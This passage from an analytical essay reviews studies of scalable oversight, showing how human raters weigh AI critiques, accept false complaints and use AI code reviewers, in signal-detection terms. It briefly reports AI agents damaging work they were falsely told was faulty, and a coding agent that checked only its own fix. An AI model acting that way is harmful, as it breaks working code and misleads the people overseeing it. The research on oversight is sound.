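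Raters did better with human-written critiques, so the comparison task could detect an improvement. But they may not have checked what they read. A critique written by a person carries that person's opinion, and a rater who simply deferred to it might agree more often with five other people. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that those model-written critiques had a large benefit. They are weak evidence that critiques in general only make raters readier to complain.

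### Later experiments

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test with AI critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later experiment, in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They suggest that judging a critique may be easier than judging an answer, and judging a critique of a critique easier still. They gave graduates multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most of them, from a Chinese university entrance exam in mathematics and a test for English majors. Some participants saw two answers by a Qwen2.5 model, each with its reasoning, before answering the question. Others also saw two critiques by the same model, each comparing the two answers and giving its own conclusion.

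| Questions and model | Correct with two AI answers | Correct with two AI critiques added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model (7B) | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model (72B) | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model (7B) | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger model (72B) | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Average accuracy was 62.1% without critiques and 64.5% with them. The percentages fit one response to each of 64 questions per setting, which would mean six more correct responses out of 256 with critiques. The standard error of the difference would then be about four points, nearly twice the difference. When the model also critiqued its own critiques, the average was 64.1%. Most of the benefit came from seeing the AI's answers, since people working alone got 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones right.

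Wen, Lou and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion because they compare people with the AI. In three of the four settings, people who read the critiques were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques themselves, so they were not just copying the critic. But this doesn't show that the critiques helped, because people who saw only the two answers were already more accurate than those answers in all four settings. With the smaller model's critiques of mathematics answers, average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while only two more responses out of 64 were correct.

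Participants could also choose an option that neither AI answer gave, and both answers might be right or both wrong, so this is not a pure forced choice. The informative cases have one right and one wrong answer. In separate tests without people, Qwen2.5 14B reached the correct answer in 55.5% of such cases and Gemma2 9B in 42.3%. If the critics in the human experiment were similarly weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, their critiques could give participants little help.

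Critiques written by people again did better. In five other sets of questions, adding human critiques to human answers raised average accuracy from 75.7% to 80.3%, with a gain in every set. However, a majority vote among people who saw only the answers reached 78.8% with roughly the same total effort. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several people's opinions, which would also explain the success of human critiques in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues.

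A one-sided argument resembles a critique of only one of the two answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a model argued for a randomly chosen verdict on a claim about COVID-19, so its side did not indicate whether the claim was true. Human judges' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When two models argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. This favours showing critiques of both answers, although attacking one answer is not quite the same as arguing for the other.

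Studies in which people judge one item at a time are less protected from changes in readiness to complain, but two of them suggest what kind of help improves accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people judge whether single claims were true. Most forms of AI help, including the model's verdicts and its reasoning, made no significant difference, but help with search and evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave reviewers of court cases citations to the relevant documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points over 204 cases. Correct rejections rose by 33 points in one category of major errors, and correct acceptances rose by 13 points in a category of minor ones. These gains come from different categories, so they don't show how well reviewers told flawed from sound within one set of cases, but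 greater readiness to complain alone would be expected to reduce correct acceptances. In both studies, the help that improved accuracy gave people material they could check for themselves.

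## When raters accept complaints that are false

A rater with a critique has to judge the critic's complaints as well as the work. This is a second detection task, like deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer. Accepting a true complaint is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm, so raters have a sensitivity and a criterion for complaints, as they do for code or summaries. A rater who accepts 80% of true complaints and 20% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.7, while one who accepts 80% of both has a d′ of 0, meaning they don't distinguish true complaints from false ones.

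### Where assisted false alarms come from

Some of an assisted rater's false alarms are false complaints that the critic suggested and the rater accepted. The rest are the rater's own. Suppose the critic makes a false complaint about a share g of clean items, the rater accepts a share a of those complaints, and the rater would falsely report a share u of clean items anyway. If these are independent, the assisted false alarm rate is

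F = u + (1 − u) × g × a

The factor (1 − u) avoids double-counting items the rater would have complained about without the critic. Working alone, the hypothetical rater from the earlier examples reports flaws in 16% of clean items, and the critic flags 30% of clean items. If the rater accepts 40% of the critic's false complaints, F = 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 0.26, the same rate as in the selective loosening example.

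The *STORYSUMM* experiment gives a rough value for a, the chance that a false complaint sways a rater who would otherwise accept the work. GPT-4 had to name a possible inconsistency in every summary, so every faithful summary drew a false complaint (g = 1), and assisted readers rejected 42% of the faithful summaries. That makes a 42% if they would have rejected none of these summaries without help, or about 30% if they would have rejected 17%. We can't estimate a from OpenAI's summary experiment, because nobody judged the complaints that raters chose not to copy.

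Raters themselves can account for a large share of the false complaints, as the mistaken marks in *Real-World Summarization* showed, and assistance may also change that share. Raters who rely on the critic may search less and make fewer false complaints of their own, while raters made suspicious by the critic may make more.

*Over-acceptance* means accepting a critic's false complaint that the rater would not have made alone. If 25% of assisted raters accept a false complaint and 5% of unassisted raters make the same one, over-acceptance is about 20 percentage points. Measuring it therefore requires unassisted raters who judge the same items.

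Accepting a nitpick is a different problem, because the complaint is true. The rater who took two points off the answer about the Isle of Man Treasury gave too much weight to a real but trivial omission. Better checking would only have confirmed the complaint, but clearer rules about severity might have helped.

### Translators and planted false errors

The most direct evidence on false complaints comes from machine translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review translations already marked for errors. Each mark identified the words at fault, the type of error and its severity. The translators could delete marks, change them or add more, and they didn't know whether a mark came from themselves, another translator or an AI system.

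The researchers added false error marks to one document in each of two language pairs. They picked a word or two at random where none of three translators had found an error, and labelled it a major error of a random type. The translators deleted 82.3% of these marks in Chinese–English and 70.8% in English–German. They left 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged, respectively, and edited the rest.

In the other documents, translators deleted 25.3% of a colleague's marks in Chinese–English and 20.9% in English–German. If we treat all the colleagues' marks as true, and count every mark the translators kept as accepted, they accepted 75% of true marks and 18% of false ones in Chinese–English, and 79% and 29% in English–German. These rates give a d′ of about 1.6 and 1.4. The real values are probably higher, since some of the colleagues' marks must have deserved deletion.

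Individual raters varied widely around these averages. The median English–German translator kept 13.5% of the false marks, but one kept 78.8%. If all ten translators for that language pair reviewed the document, that translator accounts for about 8 of the 24.8 points. Anyone who employs assisted raters could plant a few false complaints to find out who accepts nearly everything.

A real critic's false complaints are probably harder to reject than random marks on correct words, which come with no argument. A critique explains what is supposedly wrong, and a critic is more likely to err where the work looks odd.

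Raters may become more cautious after they see the AI fail. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), the AI sometimes left a planted error unmarked by design. In the documents that came directly afterwards, annotators accepted only 73% of its marks, a smaller share than in other documents. That reaction is sensible, but they may only have demanded more evidence for every mark, true or false.

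### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Three experiments from 2026 compare how people respond to correct and incorrect AI advice. They tested advice on other tasks, not critiques of code or summaries, and critiques may work differently.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave crowd workers questions on subjects from long stories to deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. Assisted participants first saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence:

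| | Questions | Correct without help | Correct with suggestions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.46, close to the 0.4 from the much larger set of decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed.

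Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the figures show little sign that people accepted suggestions too readily on average. People working alone answered only 19% of the second group of questions correctly, so a wrong suggestion usually replaced another wrong answer. If anything, people were slightly more accurate on these questions with suggestions. Those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, because it is only about 1.7 standard errors.

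On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, the majority of unassisted raters chose the right answer, while the majority of assisted raters followed the AI to a wrong one. Several of these were tedious problems that a careful person could solve, and raters apparently used the AI's suggestion as a shortcut. On 24 other questions, a correct suggestion led the majority to the right answer.

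For a few questions, raters judged whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. A correct suggestion changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on six of these, and the assistant was deceptive in all six. Suggestions that only made people more suspicious would produce the same pattern. However, six is a very small number, and the assistant was deceptive in about two-thirds of the transcripts in the collection.

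*EduPanel* is closer to critique assistance because some of its planted errors were unjustified criticism. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. They warned the experts to verify the AI's scores but did not mention the planted errors.

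If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, a d′ of about 1.1 for telling good advice from bad. They objected to 51% of the errors that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh, so 60% of the unjustified criticism passed without a clear objection.

An expert who doesn't object to an error hasn't necessarily accepted it. The experts changed their scores in only 21% of the 312 cases where they saw a planted error, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the error, which is about 11 cases, or 4% of the total. They also seldom used good advice, revising just 17% of their scores after seeing it. For a video on meiosis, the AI rightly objected that the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation in the first round, and one wrote that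 they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A rater who lacks that knowledge can't verify a true complaint any better than a false one.

The rates from these experiments are not strictly comparable, but together they give a sense of the range:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, where the AI contradicted a first judgement | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |
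| Xu and colleagues, either of two suggestions adopted | 77% | 61% | 0.5 |
| *EduPanel*, no objection | 90% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Riley and colleagues, English–German, mark not deleted | 79% | 29% | 1.4 |
| Riley and colleagues, Chinese–English, mark not deleted | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |

Professionals checking short, specific claims in their own field did best, and crowd workers facing hard questions did much worse. Expertise, task difficulty and the crudeness of the planted errors could all contribute to the difference.

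The third experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured something close to over-acceptance. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases. An AI assistant advised some of them whether each of seven legal requirements was satisfied, and quoted the case files in support. The researchers counted over-reliance when an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation and an unassisted student judged the same requirement correctly. They counted appropriate reliance when the assisted student followed a correct recommendation and the unassisted student judged wrongly. Assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Over-reliance affected a few cases for each requirement, and the gains from appropriate reliance outweighed the losses.

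The study also gives rejection rates for defective and sound cases, from which d′ follows:

| Consequence of the defect | Defective cases | Defective cases rejected, alone and assisted | Sound cases rejected, alone and assisted | d′, alone and assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% | 1.5, 2.3 |
| Smaller judgment | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Amended filing | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% | 1.6, 2.1 |

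These values are rough because there were so few defective cases, and the first rise in rejections amounts to a single case. But a greater willingness to reject work can't explain the results, because false alarms fell substantially in two of the three categories. The improvement is in the combined accuracy of student and assistant. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement, and the pair was usually only one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone.

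This assistant could also mark a requirement as satisfied, which may be why false alarms fell. Students working alone objected to many sound filings, and a recommendation with a quotation could lead them to drop an objection. A critic that only lists flaws can indicate that a filing is sound only by listing none.

### Why developers ignore most AI suggestions

Software developers seem to have the opposite problem. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers on 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, but 56.5% of those that people suggested. The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects alone (16.7% and 53.7%), so it isn't due to AI agents raising different kinds of issue.

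Low adoption shows that developers accept too few complaints only if the complaints they rejected were true. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0%, somebody fixed the problem in a different way, so they accepted the complaint but not the proposed code. If 28.7% of all unadopted suggestions were incorrect, those would make up about 24% of everything the AI agents suggested, far too little to explain why developers left 83% unadopted. But at least 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started received no reply, and the unanswered suggestions may have been worse, or nobody may have read them.

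Raters may also respond differently to a complaint when they know its source. Riley and colleagues hid the source of each mark from their translators, who left 71% to 75% of AI marks in place, compared with 75% to 79% of marks by other people. The open-source developers could see which comments came from an AI agent. They might reasonably trust a colleague who knows the project more than an AI agent, and it is more awkward to ignore a colleague than a bot.

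The work each response takes could explain why people accept too much in some settings and too little in others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check what appeared to be an AI's readings of carbon emission figures in company reports. When participants who flagged an error also had to supply the correction, they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong readings. Accepting was easier in that task, whereas on a software project it is easier to ignore a comment.

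The critique experiments fit this pattern. In Tufano and colleagues' study, the critic's complaints were already in the review, and developers had to take an extra step to remove one. They kept about four-fifths of them. OpenAI's summary raters had to take an extra step to copy a complaint, and they used about one out of a possible eight. The tasks and critics differed too much for this comparison to prove anything, but a direct test would be simple. Researchers could give two groups the same complaints, have one group delete those it rejects and the other add those it accepts, and compare how many true and false complaints each group files.

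Paying for accuracy may not offset the effort it takes. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a performance bonus had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably.

### Deciding before seeing the critique

One proposed remedy is to have raters record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Google DeepMind, reports that earlier research found this can reduce over-reliance. The experts in *EduPanel* worked this way and almost never moved their scores towards a planted error.

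However, they rarely moved towards correct advice either, which suggests that deciding first makes people reluctant to accept any advice. The participants in Berger and colleagues' data had also decided first, and they accepted far less advice than those of Xu and colleagues, who saw the suggestions before answering. Yet the two groups were almost equally bad at telling right advice from wrong, with d′ values of 0.4 and 0.46 respectively. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and some of Xu and colleagues' participants would have given the AI's answer anyway. Still, it suggests that deciding first mostly makes people apply a stricter criterion for accepting advice. That is useful if false complaints are common or harmful, but a disadvantage if the critic's main value is that it finds flaws the rater has missed.

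### Quotations and evidence

Quotations help raters reject false complaints more directly, because they make each complaint easier to check. The assistant in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* first extracted quotations from the case files, discarded any it could not find again in the original, and then wrote a recommendation based on the rest. The reader could open the original page with the passage highlighted. This procedure guarantees that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the conclusion.

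The help was greatest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Their errors fell by 62% when they had to find evidence for the balance of a debt, but by only 5% when they had to compare the sums requested in two known documents. No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so we can't tell how much the quotations contributed. A critic of summaries could easily save raters a similar search by quoting the passage that a summary contradicts or omits. A critic of code can quote the line it objects to, but that line may not be enough to show whether the program will fail.

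A more radical option is to show raters the evidence without the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* compared nine kinds of assistance on 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. When people saw only search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone.

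When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below the unassisted level where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. An ordinary critique is similar, because it also states a conclusion and argues for it. A critique could instead offer only evidence, for example by placing a sentence of the summary beside the relevant passage and leaving the rater to compare them. No one appears to have tested this kind of critique against an ordinary one.

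The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. By a later round of the study, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with the AI's confidence score made people less accurate. A remedy that works for new raters may therefore need retesting once they gain experience.

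### Arguments on both sides

A critic could also argue both for and against the work. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. Participants reported illegal posts on a mock social network and had to choose the German law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single recommended law with a short justification, while another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. Every participant received correct help with one post and misleading help with another.

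| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choices, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time, AI right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was right, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. At face value, the arguments give better results overall unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. But the arguments were not the only difference between the groups. A preselected answer is easy to accept, so removing it may have produced part of the gain. Many of the laws also had only weak or placeholder arguments, which could have made the options easier to sort than they would be in practice.

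Other results for two-sided arguments are mixed. Opposing arguments helped people judge claims about COVID-19, as the previous section described. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing raters two full AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped them where the AI was right nor hurt them where it was wrong. Raters did significantly better with evidence alone. They may have thought the opposing arguments cancelled out and ignored both.

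In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, better classification did not make people more lenient. When the misleading help favoured a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments for and against chose a severe measure, such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw one recommendation. That difference could be due to chance.

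## How the critic's own readiness to complain reaches the rater

Like a rater, a critic has a sensitivity, which is how well it tells flawed work from sound work, and a criterion, which is how readily it complains. The wording of a request can change the critic's criterion without improving its sensitivity. When the criterion loosens, the critic makes more false complaints, and some of the extra ones end up in the rater's verdicts.

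### Critics that have to object

Forced critiquing, in which the critic must name a flaw whatever it reads, sets the loosest possible criterion for complaining. Saunders and colleagues trained a model that worked this way. In one published sample, an answer listed three ways to handle the instrumental accompaniment in Bach's motets. The model gave only an 18% chance that the answer contained a flaw, but it still produced three distinct complaints, including one that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means. A human judge marked all three as unhelpful, although the model had given the "a cappella" complaint a helpfulness score of 0.505.

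If every item gets a critique, whether flawed or clean, a rater who counts the existence of a critique as evidence of a flaw learns nothing about which items are flawed. The critic can inform the rater only through the content of its complaints or the scores attached to them.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can make a critic more willing to object without requiring it to. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

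The third prompt made most of the models reject more programs, both flawed and sound. The simplest example is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose catch rate on one of the three benchmarks rose from 91.5% to 94.5% while its false alarm rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. Its d′ was 2.0 with either prompt, but c fell from −0.36 to −0.60. The prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if a model does no private reasoning, writing the explanation can't have caused the rejection. Apparently the request for a fix was enough to make the models reject more programs.

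*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Sabry Farrag, November 2026) repeated the test with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table gives average rates for both studies. The d′ and c values are calculated from those averages, so they are only a rough guide to the individual models.

| Models and labels | Request | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
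|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | Verdict only | 88.5% | 41.9% | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| | Explain and fix | 92.1% | 60.7% | 1.14 | −0.84 |
| Newer models, original labels | Verdict only | 93.2% | 14.9% | 2.53 | −0.23 |
| | Explain and fix | 94.4% | 20.3% | 2.42 | −0.38 |
| Newer models, adjudicated labels | Verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4.11 | −0.27 |
| | Explain and fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 3.97 | −0.42 |

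The last two rows are the most trustworthy, because Farrag had checked disputed labels against the written requirements. The richer request raised false alarms by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2), while the share of buggy programs that the models accepted barely fell, from 1.0% to 0.8%. If we treat all the verdicts as independent, d′ fell by little more than one standard error and c by between two and three. The richer request therefore mostly loosened the models' criterion for rejecting a program, and there is no sign that it made them more discerning.

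### Why the original effect was larger

In the original study, the richer request raised false alarms by 18.8 points on average. Some of those false alarms were correct rejections of programs mislabeled as correct. The released tests for one benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), defined their checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed. The benchmark also repeated programs across its 533 pairs, which covered only 91 distinct tasks, so eight supposedly correct programs that failed stronger tests counted against reviewers 46 times. Among the programs labeled buggy, 28 differed from apparently correct ones only in their indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore.

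But wrong labels don't explain most of the gap between the studies. When the newer models were scored against the same faulty labels, their false alarms rose by only 5.4 points. The models, their settings and the system prompt had all changed, so the replication can't show which mattered most.

Part of the gap also arises because the same shift in criterion changes the false alarm rate most when that rate is near 50%, where the bell curve is tallest. If the newer models' criterion for clean programs had loosened as much as the original models' did, their false alarm rate would have risen by about 6 points, from 3.7% to about 9.5%. In percentage points, the original shift was more than eight times as large as the one with adjudicated labels, but in standard deviations it was only about twice as large.

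The adjudicated figures may be slightly too favourable to the models. The search for hidden defects concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected, so defective programs that every model accepted may still count as correct.

### What the rater gets in return

An explanation gives a rater something to check, unlike a bare verdict. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of cases, according to AI judges, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests. But a larger share of rejections are wrong when the models also explain and fix. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about 35% of those rejections are of correct programs, compared with about 25% when the models give only a verdict.

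Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. Nearly half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of the failure, and another 14% relied on an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the explanations must have been right, because some of the labels were faulty, but the rest were accusations of serious error that a rater would have to investigate.

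A rater who accepts a complaint about a working program can also break the program by applying the proposed fix. Among fixes to programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), an earlier study of the same effect, tested prompts that did not require a fix. One told the model to list everything the code was supposed to do and then check each item, which made it less prone to finding fault too early. A developer could also ask for an explanation only after the critic has rejected a program, though nobody appears to have tested whether that avoids the extra false alarms.

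### Suggesting that flaws are common

A request for a fix may loosen the criterion because it implies that something is broken. Good evidence from another task shows that language models adjust their criterion to what they are told about the mix of items. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open models and their chat versions whether a person or an AI had written a set of German texts. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) by 1.19 on average and sensitivity (d′) by only 0.14. The criterion moved in two thirds of the comparisons. In the rest, it didn't move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text.

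Some adjustment is appropriate, but five of the six chat models overreacted, shifting their log-odds 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the stated shares justified. Code critics may overreact less, and "find the bugs" is a vaguer hint than a percentage. Still, a critic told in every request that the work is faulty could easily end up with a looser criterion than its developers intended. Farrag also cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents were told that work verified as correct was faulty, and then damaged it.

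### From the critic's criterion to the rater's verdict

An early trial by Saunders and colleagues gives some direct evidence that raters file more complaints when the critic offers more. They varied how many complaints the critique of a summary contained:

| Complaints shown | Complaints the rater filed | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 |
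| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 |

Raters didn't adopt most of the suggestions. Going from none to eight added only 0.57 complaints, about one for every fourteen suggestions shown. But the second four suggestions added nearly as many complaints as the first four, and the difference between the last two rows is more than two standard errors. Nobody checked how many of the extra complaints were valid. Raters spent no longer on an answer with eight suggestions than on one with none, so they had little time to check the extra suggestions unless the critique saved them time elsewhere.

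The earlier formula for assisted false alarms gives an estimate of the effect on clean work. The table again assumes a rater who reports flaws in 16% of clean items when working alone and accepts 40% of the critic's false complaints:

| Critic | Clean items flagged by the critic | Clean items reported by the assisted rater |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, verdict only | 3.7% | 17% |
| Newer models, explain and fix | 5.9% | 18% |
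| Original models, verdict only | 41.9% | 30% |
| Original models, explain and fix | 60.7% | 36% |
| Forced to object | 100% | 50% |

The richer request raises the rater's false alarm rate by six percentage points with a poor critic but by less than one with an accurate critic, and in that case the explanation may well be worth it. Forcing the critic to complain triples the rater's false alarm rate, even though the rater rejects most of the false complaints. The real effect of forcing is probably smaller, because a critic with nothing to say tends to produce weak complaints that are easier to reject. But a rater who has to reject many of them in a row may stop reading closely.

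### How accurate current AI reviewers are

The d′ of about 4 in the replication comes from short programs, mostly with planted bugs. On real projects, AI reviewers miss far more. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects back to the code changes that introduced them, then had AI agents review those changes. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, did so in 47.7%. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. On one company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%.

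Every change in that test contained a known bug, so the test can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. Counting only the first five comments limits how much an agent can gain by complaining about everything, but an agent that would otherwise make two comments could still improve its score by making five.

Critics with similarly high catch rates can have very different false alarm rates. Farrag describes a 2026 benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A rater working with the worst of these critics would be wrongly told that more than half of the sound designs were flawed.

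A more capable system does not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. But a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra accepted no buggy programs and rejected 18.2% of correct ones on one benchmark, where the six main models averaged 8.8%. These figures use labels from before the final adjudication, so some of the rejections may have been right. The agent could run code, which should have helped it discard false complaints. However, in 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it ran only its own fixed version of the program, which confirmed that the fix worked but did not test whether the original failed.

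The best evidence on criticism of scientific papers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models from late 2025. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

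These percentages measure precision, which gave the AI reviewers an advantage because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Human reviewers might also have scored higher if they could have submitted only their five strongest points. Even with this limit, the scientists found that the AI reviewers inflated minor issues. The AI reviewers also raised the same points as one another 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. When two AI reviews contain the same complaint, the second is therefore weaker confirmation than a second human opinion would be.

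### How deployed tools choose a threshold

Companies that sell AI code review have a strong reason to keep the criterion strict, since developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI made this choice for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. In their formula, a complaint is worth showing if its expected benefit is greater than the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If p is the probability that the complaint is correct, S the saving if it is, V the cost of checking and A the damage if it is false, the tool should show the complaint when

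p × S − V − (1 − p) × A > 0

which is the same as

p > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose checking a complaint takes one hour and a false alarm does two further hours' worth of damage. A bug that would waste ten hours later is worth reporting if the critic is more than 25% sure of it, while one that would waste three hours needs more than 60%. A flaw that would waste half an hour isn't worth reporting even if the critic is certain. The formula excludes nitpicks as well as doubtful complaints, and it implies that no single threshold suits every project.

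Developers can instruct the Codex reviewer to use a higher or lower threshold, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A lower threshold catches more problems but raises more false alarms, much as longer critiques did for CriticGPT. When the reviewer had access to the whole code base and could run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, a combination that only a gain in sensitivity can produce. Farrag found a smaller effect of the same kind when models saw the results of running each task's own examples. Both kinds of error fell slightly, although with adjudicated labels the drop in false alarms could be due to chance.

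Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a similar product, describes a separate verification step. Several agents look for different kinds of problem, and the system then checks each candidate against the code's behaviour before showing it. If no candidate passes, the tool reports that it found no issues. Customers can redefine which problems count as important, limit the number of nitpicks, or require each complaint to cite the line that supports it. The first two options mostly change the criterion. The citation rule may also improve sensitivity, if real bugs are easier to support with a line of code than imaginary ones.

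A verification step doesn't guarantee better discrimination, however. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original program and the critic's fix on the same tests, and withdraws the rejection if the fix does worse or changes nothing. In the replication, this filter cut false alarms on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. Discrimination (d′) stayed at about 3.6 while the criterion (c) moved from −0.63 to −0.45, so the filter mainly made the critic less ready to reject programs.

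The companies' own figures from everyday use can't show how well these tools tell flawed code from sound code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That would be the error rate only if the engineers had checked every finding and marked every mistake, and people let many false complaints pass even when judging them is their whole task. Anthropic also reports that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Either better judgement or a looser criterion could produce that rise. At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is better evidence that the comments were useful, but a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer.

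A strict criterion also makes a critic's lack of complaints less reassuring to raters. Take the critic from the earlier examples, which flags 80% of flawed items and 30% of clean ones. If half of all items are flawed, 22% of those it passes contain a flaw. Suppose its developers tighten the criterion until it flags only 50% of flawed items, while its ability to tell flawed items from clean ones stays the same. It then flags about 9% of clean items, but 35% of the items it passes are flawed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without complaints as a guarantee of safety. Raters who do so would make fewer false complaints with the stricter critic but miss more flaws.

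## What the difference means for training AI on assisted ratings

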